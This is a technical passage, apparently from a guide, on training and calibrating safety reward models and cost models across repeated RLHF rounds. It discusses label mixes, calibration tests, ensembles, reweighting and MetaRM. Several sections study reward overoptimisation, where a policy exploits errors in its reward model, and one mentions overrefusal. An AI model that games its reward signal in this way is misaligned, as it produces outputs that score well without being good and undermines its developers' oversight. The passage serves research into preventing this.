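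To test how much the safety labels contribute, Dai and colleagues trained a model on the first round's harmlessness rankings alone. It ordered 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels. The scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold separated them. The full cost model, which also used the labels, ordered 74.5% of pairs correctly and matched 95.6% of the labels, so training on them improved the rankings as well.

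*Llama 2* describes a similar test, in which Meta added an auxiliary loss for safety labels when training its safety reward model. Average ranking accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but recall, the share of unsafe answers that the model placed on the unsafe side of its midpoint, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Judged by ranking accuracy alone, the change would have seemed hardly worth making. Recall can also mislead, because a model that rated every answer unsafe would score 100%.

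When training its policy, Meta used a cut-off of 0.15 instead of the midpoint on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). On the safety test set, 89% of the answers below this cut-off were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. If the score is the probability that an answer is safe, at least 85% of answers below 0.15 should be unsafe, so the 89% is consistent with good calibration at that end of the scale.

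### Whether rankings outweigh the safety labels

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that combining rankings with labels is a structural mistake. A prompt with k answers has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so five answers give ten comparisons and five labels. Each comparison pushes the slightly worse answer towards a higher cost, even if all five are harmless. In their five-answer example, an answer labelled safe ends up with a positive cost.

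Whether that happens depends on how often the loss counts each label. Suppose all five answers are safe and start at zero cost. The answer ranked most harmful appears in four comparisons, and each pushes its cost up with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 2. If its safety label counts once, the label pushes the cost down with a strength of only 0.5, so the cost rises above zero. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every pair includes the labels of both its answers, so this label counts four times and pushes down with a strength of 2. The two pushes cancel at first, but once the other four costs drop below zero, the upward push weakens and this answer's cost falls below zero too.

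The ranking and label terms also have no lasting conflict, because costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 would satisfy every ranking and every label at once. The criticism is stronger against a version of the loss that counts each label once, especially if training stops early or penalises large scores. It does have some basis, because comparisons between two safe answers don't help to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, and their share of the ranking terms grows over repeated rounds, reaching 83% by the third.

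The same paper presents evidence that the cost model from Dai and colleagues responds more to words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer says that this can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scores it 0.80, which counts as unsafe. In the other example, a user wants to get sensitive information from government databases. The answer is a refusal that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical", but it scores 0.70, which also counts as unsafe.

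The second example is more worrying for late rounds, when most answers to harmful prompts are refusals and many of them name the harm they refuse to help with. A cost model that penalises those words would train the policy to explain its refusals less. But Pandit and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate a failure, so the examples don't show how common it is.

Their alternative is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. They label any content with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. Their comparison of the two models on their own dataset therefore partly reflects how well each fits that rule, which the older cost model never learned.

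Dai and colleagues had already tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and it made the policy harmless much less efficiently than the combined model did. One plausible reason is that a classifier gives nearly the same score to all clearly harmful answers, so making a very harmful answer somewhat less harmful barely changes its score. Rankings show which of two harmful answers is worse. The experiments used different data and base models, so the older result isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to test a labels-only cost model before adopting it.

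### Lower accuracy on better answers

The clearest evidence that accuracy falls as answers improve comes from Anthropic's 2022 data. Bai and colleagues tested one preference model on held-out helpfulness pairs from each stage of their project:

| Source of the answers | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 70% |
| Retrained policies | 67% |

The model had trained on data from all three stages, so the decline doesn't come from using an old model on new answers. A well-calibrated model could also show this decline. If every pair had the same gap, accuracies of 74% and 67% would correspond to gaps of about 1.05 and 0.71, so moderately smaller differences between the answers could explain the drop.

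Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern when they kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and then raised the threshold. They suggest that telling sophisticated answers apart takes more ability, that the training data contains few very good answers, and that two high-scoring answers naturally have similar scores. More labels would help with the shortage of very good examples, which may have especially affected the last stage because it supplied the fewest comparisons, but they wouldn't make it easier to separate answers that are almost equally good. All these figures concern helpfulness, so they don't show whether judgements of harm deteriorate in the same way.

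Anthropic also tested calibration directly by plotting accuracy against the score gap on data from the first two stages. A model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with it a little more often than its score gaps implied.

Preference models that were well calibrated on labelled data were less reliable on some of what the policy learned to write. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and then trained policies to maximise the score from one of them. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other model did. Larger preference models were more robust than small ones. The models may start to misjudge the policy's writing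 earlier than this test suggests, because two models trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistakes.

Human comparisons confirmed the concern. A one-point lead in preference score should correspond to a lead of about 174 points on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings. The Elo ratings from crowdworkers' comparisons of successive versions of a policy did not match these predictions.

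Harmlessness was harder to check because, in an earlier phase of the project, the policy's harmlessness scores on red-team prompts were at the extreme upper end of the scores in the labelled data. Its helpfulness scores were well within the usual range. A calibration plot made from those labelled answers would have had almost no data for harmlessness scores as high as the policy's.

### Accuracy for each type of pair

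A single accuracy figure mixes easy pairs with hard ones. *Llama 2* gives separate results for the safety reward model with the auxiliary loss:

| Type of pair | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixed | 94.3% |
| Both-safe | 56.9% |
| Both-unsafe | 59.9% |

The model is very good at choosing a safe answer over an unsafe one, but only slightly better than chance when both answers have the same safety label. Its score on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer is somewhat inflated, because Meta had removed the pairs in which labellers preferred the unsafe answer.

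Accuracy varied just as much with the strength of the preference. It was 94.3% where labellers called one answer "significantly better", 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for "negligibly better or unsure". People also agree less when answers are similar, so the low figures don't necessarily reflect a fault in the model. But Meta found that making helpfulness comparisons 10% of the safety model's training data especially improved accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe, presumably because people choose between two harmless answers partly by how useful they are.

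These results make it possible to estimate how far accuracy would fall if only the mix of pairs changed. The calculation below applies Meta's accuracies to the shares of each pair type that Dai and colleagues found in their three rounds. For the first round it is

0.15 × 94.3% + 0.41 × 56.9% + 0.44 × 59.9% ≈ 64%

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs | 15% | 18% | 11% |
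| Expected accuracy | 64% | 64% | 61% |

A model that hadn't changed would thus lose about three points of accuracy by the third round. The loss is small, even though the share of both-safe pairs doubled, because accuracy is nearly the same on both-safe and both-unsafe pairs, so overall accuracy depends mainly on the share of mixed pairs. If harmful answers disappeared completely, accuracy would be 56.9%.

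The calculation combines two projects with different models and labelling instructions, so it illustrates the size of the effect but doesn't predict any particular system's accuracy. It also assumes that the difficulty of each type of pair doesn't change. A team can repeat it with its own figures. If overall accuracy drops by ten points and the change in the mix of pairs accounts for three, something else caused the other seven.

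### Three rounds of cost and reward models

Dai and colleagues reported the accuracy of the models they trained in each round. The last row of this table is a baseline calculated from their pair counts. It is the score a classifier would get by calling every answer safe, if the test answers had the same mix of labels as that round's data.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
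| Cost model, ranking | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Calling every answer safe | 49% | 70% | 89% |

Ranking accuracy stayed near 75% throughout, but this isn't strong evidence that the models remained reliable, because each round had its own test set. Accuracy could have stayed flat because the models improved while the pairs got harder, or because neither the models nor the difficulty changed. The way the team chose models may also have kept the figures steady, since it generally considered accuracy above 75% acceptable and picked the training run with the highest accuracy on the test set.

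The eleven-point fall in safety classification accuracy is harder to dismiss, but its timing suggests that a shortage of harmful answers didn't cause it. Accuracy fell in the second round, when 30% of answers were still harmful, and rose slightly in the third, when only 11% were. Also in the second round, the answers came from a trained policy for the first time, the prompts began to include red-team attacks, and the penalty on large scores came into use.

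Harmful answers had probably also become harder to recognise. Some red-team prompts drew answers that mixed refusal with harmful information, such as Beaver-v1's answer about murder weapons. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate stage on the way to a model that is both helpful and harmless. A classifier that has learned to distinguish full compliance from full refusal would probably struggle with these mixed answers.

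The 85.9% figure is difficult to interpret without knowing the test set's mix of safe and unsafe answers. If the third round's test set had the same mix as its training data, the cost model did worse than a rule that labels every answer safe. If the test set had equal numbers of each, the same figure would be much more impressive. Suppose the cost model is right 86% of the time on both kinds of answer, and a team gives it 10,000 answers, of which 11% are harmful. It would correctly flag about 950 harmful answers and wrongly flag about 1,250 safe ones, so more than half of the answers with a positive cost would be safe. To judge the cost model, a team needs separate error rates for safe and unsafe answers.

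Dai and colleagues also trained unified models on balanced data from all three rounds. These had ranking accuracies of 74.0% for reward and 70.4% for cost, with 85.8% accuracy on safety labels. These figures come from another test set, and nobody ran the unified and single-round models on the same pairs, so they don't show that mixing rounds makes a model worse.

### When the scores move closer together

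Another warning sign is that a reward model begins to give similar scores to everything. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the policy at several points during PPO. The variance of the score differences shrank during training, and by the end the reward model gave the two answers nearly equal scores for most prompts. They conclude that it could no longer distinguish between answers from the changed policy.

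Another explanation is that the policy now gives almost the same refusal twice, in which case nearly equal scores are correct. Their own results support this. They measured how much each model's answers repeated one another in wording and meaning. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, repetition rose from 0.07 before PPO to 0.47 after it, and on the helpfulness data from 0.04 to 0.29.

We still need to know what people think of those pairs. If labellers are evenly divided on pairs with a gap of 0.1, the small gap is accurate. If four out of five prefer the answer that the reward model also favours, the gap should be about 1.4, so the model has missed most of the difference people see. A few hundred labels on the policy's current answers would show which explanation is right. They should come before any remedy that widens the gaps, including the one Dou and colleagues propose, because widening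 the gaps between answers that really are alike would make a calibrated model overconfident.

Training methods can widen the gaps between scores while barely improving judgement. In an experiment on its helpfulness reward model, Meta subtracted a margin inside the loss to require larger gaps for pairs with stronger preferences. *Llama 2* reports that average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to about 63%, but the scores moved towards the extremes and split into two clusters. A simple calculation shows that a margin can also make the scores overstate agreement. If people split 88 to 12 on a pair and every label carries a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.9 instead of 2, which corresponds to 95% agreement under the ordinary formula. *Llama 2* suggests further work on reward calibration because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of scores.

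*Llama 2* also describes its reward models as well calibrated because their average scores rose with human ratings on a seven-point scale. This is useful evidence that better answers get higher scores, but it is a looser test, since average scores could rise steadily with the ratings even if every gap between scores were twice as large as it should be.

### Calibration work from 2025 and 2026

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to reading score gaps as agreement rates. The researchers had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's data 12 times each, and sorted the pairs into five groups by score gap. In the group with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs, and it matched the original human label less than half the time. In the group with the largest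 gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on more than half of the pairs and matched the human label on 83%.

Consistency therefore rose with the gap, as it should. But GPT-4's repeated answers measure only its own consistency, and people may disagree for reasons that don't affect GPT-4's answers. The reward model had also trained on these pairs, so its gaps may fit the recorded labels more closely than they would fit new ones.

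In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained reward models only on pairs with large gaps. As they kept less of the data, the accuracy implied by the models' gaps rose, while actual accuracy stayed about the same. They call the implied figure "calibrated accuracy" and treat its rise as an improvement. But it is an improvement only if the models were underconfident to begin with, because the filtering made them more confident without making them more accurate.

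The filtered data did produce better policies according to GPT-4. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers was 80.1% with all of the data and 89.8% with 60% of it, the best of several proportions tested. A reward model can evidently be more useful for training without being better calibrated. A team that uses the scores as probabilities, for example to set a limit on cost, still has to check them against people's judgements.

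*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) builds calibration into the training of a safety reward model. Calibration is defined here for single answers, so 80% of all answers that score 0.8 should be good. The model takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input. It is trained on safe and unsafe labels, and also on comparisons of the same answer under a stricter and a more lenient version of a rule. Since rewritten rules don't always become stricter as intended, the researchers keep a pair of versions only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that the stricter one catches more than 95% of what the lenient one flags.

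When Jiang and colleagues removed the comparisons based on severity, calibration error increased. This is some evidence that comparisons do not necessarily worsen a model's judgment of where harm begins, although these comparisons are between versions of a rule, not pairs of answers. They also argue that ordinary safety classifiers make poor training signals because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and link such signals to overrefusal.

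If a team revises its labelling instructions between rounds, the correct zero point for its cost model moves too. An ordinary cost model doesn't take the instructions as input, so old and new labels pull its zero point in different directions.

### A test for each round

The first part of the test is a reliability plot for the reward model. The team samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has people label them without seeing the scores, and sorts the pairs into bands by score gap. For each band, the team compares the model's predicted rate of agreement with the labelers to the actual rate. The predictions below use a typical gap for each band, and the last two columns are invented examples of what a team might find.

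| Score gap | Predicted agreement | Gaps twice too large | Visible difference missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 56% | 53% | 70% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 68% | 59% | 74% |
| 1 to 2 | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Above 2 | 95% | 82% | 95% |

If all the gaps are twice as large as they should be, dividing the scores by two fixes the problem without new training. If people agree on 70% of the pairs that the model scores nearly equally, a single scaling factor can't help, because it would also change the larger gaps, which are already right. The team should read those pairs and look for what the model is missing.

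These pairs should be sampled before any filtering, because dropping near-ties could hide overconfidence about the policy's ordinary output. If there are enough labels, a separate plot for pairs in which both answers score highly would test the range where Bai and colleagues found the most problems.

Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes up to 97 labels to estimate one pair's agreement rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Pooling different pairs with similar gaps gives the same precision with about the same number of labels. Using 400 pairs per band, each from a different prompt, reduces the margin of error to about five points.

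A similar plot for the cost model should show the share of answers that people label unsafe at each cost. The share should be near 5% at a cost of −3, 27% at −1, 50% at 0 and 73% at +1. The ranking terms also affect the spread of the costs, so some deviation far from zero is less serious than a 50% point that isn't at zero. If people label half of the answers with a cost of −1.5 as unsafe, the model's threshold of zero is too lenient by 1.5 points.

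Random sampling is inefficient once the policy is safe. At the 2.45% harm rate of the final policy from Dai and colleagues, a thousand answers would include only about 25 harmful ones. The team can sample more answers with costs near or above zero, then reweight the results to match the natural mix when calculating overall rates. It should still label some answers with very low costs, because it would otherwise miss harmful answers that the cost model confidently rates as safe. If 300 randomly chosen low-cost answers include no harmful ones, the harm rate in that group is probably below 1%.

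The second part is a test set in which both the prompts and the answers stay fixed. It should contain mixed pairs from every earlier round and every category of harm, including refusals that also give away harmful information. It should also include borderline cases, such as a correct answer about killing a frozen process and a refusal that names the crime it won't help with. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in some of these would test for sensitivity to keywords, since the cost should hardly change when the meaning doesn't. Several people should label each case, and relabel it whenever the instructions change.

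Each round's reward and cost models then score both this fixed set and a fresh sample from the current policy. If a new model does worse than its predecessor on the fixed set, it has lost an ability the older model had. If both models do equally well on the fixed set but are less accurate on the fresh sample, the new pairs are harder or of a kind neither model has learned. The reliability plot helps to tell which: score gaps that still match how often people agree indicate close pairs, while confident errors indicate a kind of pair the models haven't learned.

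The team should report results on the fixed set separately for mixed, both-safe and both-unsafe pairs, with separate error rates for safe and unsafe answers. It must also keep the set out of training and avoid using it to choose between training runs. Otherwise, a stable result could just mean that each round the team picked the model that happened to do best on those cases.

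## Retraining the reward model on several rounds of data

After each round, a team has a new batch of labels, plus the labels and models from earlier rounds. It has to decide which data to train the next reward model on, whether to keep using the older reward models, and which model to start training the policy from.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Latest round only, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
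| Scores for training the policy | Latest reward model, several reward models together, or one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting point of the policy | Original checkpoint, last round's policy, or a point in between |

These decisions still matter in 2026, even though developers also score answers with programs that verify them or language models that grade them against written criteria. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a preference reward model as the main reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify an answer. Programs can't verify most judgements about harm either.

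### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues compared these options over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labelers, so every answer had a known true score. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these labels and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds and tested the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

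Keeping the labels from every round and restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each time worked best. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted each time still had a positive gold score at that distance, even when the reward model was trained on only the latest labels. The reward model's average score also moved closer to the gold score with each round. This is the strongest evidence against the concern that repeated rounds make reward models worse.

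The gains flattened after about three rounds, partly because each round added proportionally less data. If a team keeps all its labels and each round is the same size, the second round doubles the total, but the fourth adds only a third. This can't fully explain the flattening, since the gains also shrank for most of the methods that didn't accumulate labels. Developers often run more than three rounds anyway. Interconnects' *frontier model post training* counts four preference rounds for Nvidia's Nemotron, five for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1. It suggests that the reasons are mostly practical, since labelling companies deliver data in batches and small training runs help developers find problems early.

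Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. Average scores can obscure errors among the highest-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also put the two models' scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. Even with more rounds, training still needs to stop early enough in each one to limit overoptimisation.

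The experiment tested general instruction-following, not safety. The instructions came from the same pool in every round, and nothing in the setup made harmful answers disappear from the data. The gold model's scoring criteria also stayed fixed, which favours keeping old labels because none of them could go out of date. Each four-round run took about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor, so a team could feasibly repeat the experiment with harmful and borderline prompts and a fixed safety classifier as the labeller.

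Wolf and colleagues also connect repeated rounds to performative prediction, the theory of models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. A reward model is "performatively stable" if training a policy on it, labelling that policy's answers and retraining would produce the same reward model. Under certain conditions, repeated rounds converge steadily to such a model. PPO generally breaks one of these conditions, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy. Even a stable reward model could still score a kind of harm wrongly if its policy no longer shows that harm, because the model has to fit only the answers that its own policy writes.

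### More labels or newer labels

By the fourth round, a reward model trained on all the labels had 4,000 pairs, while one trained on only the latest labels had 1,000. The advantage of keeping all the labels could therefore come from the variety of the data or from its size.

The fixed-size sample helps to separate the two, because it also contained 1,000 pairs but drew them equally from all four rounds. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, it did slightly better than the latest labels alone and worse than the full collection. Size therefore seems to explain most of the full collection's advantage. Old labels also seem nearly as useful as new ones, since replacing three quarters of the newest labels with older ones did not visibly reduce performance.

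Bai and colleagues tested whether old labels are enough on their own. Crowdworkers preferred policies trained with the later data, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues then compared two runs with equal amounts of data and identical settings. Crowdworkers still preferred the policy trained on a mixture of old and new data over the one trained only on old data. The mixture contained about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online sets.

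Even the equal-size comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the newer answers. Each policy was trained on the prompts from its own comparison data and on model-written prompts, so the newer prompts may have helped too. Bai and colleagues also couldn't have tested the online data alone at this size, because they had only 22,000 online comparisons.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a reward model needs some fresh labels and that adding old ones helps as long as the labelling standard stays the same. Neither experiment measured harmlessness.

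### Restarting the policy or continuing

The policy's starting point mattered more than the choice of labels. When Wolf and colleagues sampled labels from all rounds and restarted the policy each time, it improved with every round. They also sampled labels the same way but continued from the last policy. That policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth.

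They attribute the failure to a loss of variety. A policy that nearly always gives the same answer rarely produces a better one for training to reinforce, even if the new reward model is accurate. The KL penalty doesn't return such a policy to the original either, because it measures the distance from the policy at the start of each round. A policy carried over from round to round can therefore move further and further from the original.

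A compromise is to start each round from parameters between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. This interpolation improved the average gold score from round to round, more so with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting avoids this problem, but it discards the training already done and limits how far the policy can improve.

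*Llama 2* describes another way a model can get worse at some tasks between rounds. Meta trained each early version on answers chosen by rejection sampling from the previous version only, so version 3 was trained only on version 2's samples. Version 3 improved overall but became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and reports, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably.

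This regression shows that a policy can lose a skill while its overall quality rises, but it isn't evidence about reward models because it concerns the answers that the policy imitates. In safety training, a policy might similarly refuse more reliably in general but forget how to handle one kind of request, which an average score would hardly reveal.

Some recent work continues from the last policy anyway. In *DRIFT* (2025), which learns from users' dissatisfaction, each iteration starts from the previous checkpoint and adds newly created preference data. It trains on each new set only once to prevent overfitting. This limits how far a single iteration can move the policy, but mistakes from early iterations can still carry over into later ones.

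### Ensembles and averaged models

Instead of merging the labels, a team can merge the reward models. An ensemble scores each answer with several models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k:

- mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- worst case: the lowest of the scores
- uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance of the scores

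Suppose four models score an answer at 2 and a fifth scores it at −3. The mean is 1, so the answer still looks good, but the worst-case score is −3. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is −1. The last two scores make it harder for the policy to exploit an error in one model, because the policy gains little from an answer unless the models agree.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, after mislabelling 25% of the pairs to imitate human disagreement. With PPO, both conservative methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance.

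This experiment had only one round, and all five reward models learned from the same labels. If those labels contain no example of some harm, the models may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confidence. Reward models from different rounds learned from different answers, so in principle their errors should overlap less. But in later rounds, a first-round model may give close to arbitrary scores to answers unlike any it learned from.

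Wolf and colleagues found that with 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores of the models from all rounds did no better overall than using the latest model alone. Averaging the models' parameters into a single model did no better either, though it takes less compute because only one model has to run during policy training. With 160-million-parameter models, the mean and worst-case ensembles improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to a single model trained on all the labels. Ensembles may therefore be more useful at the larger sizes developers use, but two small sizes are too few to establish a trend.

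Worst-case scoring can go wrong because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores. One model may score every answer two points lower than another. The lowest score would then nearly always come from that model, and the others would have almost no effect. Subtracting each model's average score on a common set of answers removes this problem. The problem is smaller for cost models because they share a zero point. Their worst case is the highest cost, so the ensemble also keeps every model's false alarms. If only the first round's cost model gives high costs to answers containing the word "kill", the useful answer about the frozen computer still gets a high cost.

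Old reward models may also become unsuitable when a team switches to a new base model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Most of the reasonably accurate ones gave similarly good results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy, even if it scored highly on their benchmark. It also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts from those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the recipe for a good reward model instead of the trained model. For repeated rounds, this favours keeping the old labels and using them to train a new reward model from the new base.

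### Reweighting old labels to match the new policy

New labels are expensive, so some researchers try to adapt the reward model using only the labels they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses importance weighting, a statistical method for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another.

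Suppose the old policy wrote answers a and b to a prompt. The probability of getting this pair with this label is

P(prompt) × old(a) × old(b) × P(label given the pair)

where old(a) is the probability that the old policy writes a. For the new policy, the expression is the same with new(a) and new(b). To make the old pairs count as they would under the new policy, we multiply each pair's loss by the ratio of the two expressions. The prompt and label terms cancel, which leaves

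w = [new(a) / old(a)] × [new(b) / old(b)]

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write answer a and three times as likely to write answer b, importance weighting counts the pair six times. The prompt and labelling probabilities cancel out of this weight only if the prompts and the labelling standard stay the same, so the weighting corrects for the change in answers but not for new prompts or revised instructions.

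The difficulty is that the weights become extremely uneven. Their average over the old pairs is always 1, but the average of their squares is at least exp(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence of the new policy from the old one. The factor of 2 is there because a pair contains two answers. A common rule of thumb is that weighted data is worth about as much as

number of pairs / average squared weight

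unweighted pairs. At a KL divergence of 2.3, the average squared weight is at least about 100. Thirty thousand pairs are then worth at most about 300. At a divergence of 10, hardly any usable data remains. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues derive leads to the same concern, because it grows in proportion to the largest weight.

They therefore flatten the weights in their main language-model experiments by raising them to the power of 0.001. After this step alone, a pair with a weight of one million counts only about 1.4% more than a pair with a weight of one. They also cap the weights by comparing the new policy with a mixture of the two policies, so the remaining correction is very mild.

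The method still beat ordinary PPO. In a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, a one-billion-parameter policy won against the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with PPO and 73.6% after three stages of the new method. In a chatbot task, the win rate rose less, from 21.3% to 24.5%.

Most of this improvement may have nothing to do with the weights. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. They tested the changes separately, with one run each:

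| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference produced 7.9 of the 9 points gained by the two-stage version. The remaining 1.1 points are within the variation between random seeds in the main experiment. Changing the strength of the flattening kept the win rate between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend.

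This success with a policy that continues from stage to stage seems to conflict with the failures that Wolf and colleagues saw. One reason may be the KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.05 in the summarisation experiments and 0.0001 in the four-round experiment. The reward scales may differ, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but the policies in the summarisation experiments had probably not overoptimised badly before each new stage began. Whether it is safe to continue from the previous policy may depend on how badly that policy has already overoptimised.

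In theory, reweighting also becomes less useful as the reward model becomes more capable. Ackermann and colleagues show that an unweighted reward model can stay wrong for the new policy even with unlimited data, but their argument assumes that the model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. A model that could represent them exactly would learn the right scores from either policy's answers, given enough data.

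In safety training, accurate weights would recreate the shortage of harmful answers that the old labels could have relieved. Suppose the old policy complied with a harmful prompt half the time and the new one complies 0.5% of the time, and treat all refusals as one answer and all compliant answers as another. A pair of refusals then gets a weight of about 4 and a mixed pair about 0.02, so each refusal pair counts roughly 200 times as much. This is appropriate for scoring what the new policy usually writes, but dangerous if the same model also has to recognise harmful answers that the policy rarely writes.

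The method also needs the probability that the original policy gave to each labelled answer. A team that might reweight its data later should save these probabilities when it samples the answers, along with the name of the policy that generated each answer.

### Spreading the scores without new labels

Dou and colleagues propose MetaRM as a remedy for reward models that give nearly equal scores to all of a later policy's answers. Each training step works as follows:

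1. The reward model scores several unlabelled answers per prompt from the current policy.
2. The method temporarily changes the model's parameters in the direction that spreads these scores apart.
3. With the changed parameters, it computes the ordinary loss on a batch of old labelled pairs.
4. It uses the gradient of that loss to update the original parameters, and discards the temporary change.

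The aim is to give an old labelled pair more influence if fitting it would also push the scores of the new answers apart. The measure of spread depends only on the size of the gaps between those scores, so any information about which new answer is better has to come from the old labels.

Unlike most experiments in this area, this one included harmlessness data. People compared each round's policy with the model before reinforcement learning, on 100 prompts per task. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy, with ties counted separately.

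| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summarisation | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about nine points, so any one of the final declines could be due to chance. But the last round was worse in all three tasks, and GPT-4's judgements of the policies showed the same pattern. Dou and colleagues conclude that the method has an upper limit that varies by task. One explanation is that the old labels eventually provide no further information about the new answers.

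In the harmlessness evaluation, people preferred the best MetaRM policy on 58% of prompts and the policy trained with ordinary PPO on 18%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of MetaRM from the effect of the extra rounds of training. A fairer test would give ordinary PPO the same number of rounds and include a policy trained with fresh labels. The reward model's accuracy on held-out labelled pairs stayed about the same as with normal training, so MetaRM didn't damage what the model had already learned.

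Neither reweighting nor MetaRM provides new evidence about whether an unfamiliar answer is harmful. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its next generation of open models, describes a similar limit in programming. Training the largest model on its own code didn't help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the generated code and used the results as an outside check, which let the model learn from its mistakes. Safety training rarely has such an automatic check, so new evidence usually has to come from labellers.

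### Which labels to keep

Published recipes mostly keep old labels for the reward model and use newer data for the policy. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all of its preference data, after removing pairs with similar answers, but trained the policy mainly on the most recent batches. Nie and colleagues also keep old pairs for their reward models, but with every update they use the latest user traffic to rebuild the set of best answers that the policy imitates. For Llama 2, Meta trained the safety reward model on all of its own safety comparisons and on Anthropic's older harmlessness data.

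This division makes sense because a reward model should give sensible scores to any answer the policy might try, including bad ones the policy has stopped writing, while the policy benefits most from comparisons between answers it could plausibly write now.

For safety, the strongest reason to keep the data from every round is that it includes more harmful examples. The three rounds from Dai and colleagues together contained 35,922 pairs with a harmful answer, more than six times as many as the third round, so training on the third round alone would discard most of these examples. Filtering out similar answers would further increase the early rounds' share of the combined data, because it would remove many of the later pairs in which both answers are refusals.

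If every round adds the same number of pairs, retraining on all the data collected so far takes 5.5 times as much reward-model training over ten rounds as retraining on only the latest batch. Labels usually cost far more than this extra computing, so the savings are a weak reason to discard old labels, and outdated labeling standards are a better one.

Suppose the labellers' instructions for three rounds were to prefer refusals that include a lecture, and the team then decides that refusals should no longer include one. If the fourth round adds as many relevant pairs as each earlier round, three quarters of the labels will still be for the lecture. A reward model trained on everything would predict that people prefer the lecture 75% of the time and score it about 1.1 points higher than the plain refusal. Keeping all the data would therefore preserve the old rule, and the new labels wouldn't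 outnumber the old ones until the seventh round. The four-round experiment couldn't reveal this problem because its labeller never changed the rules.

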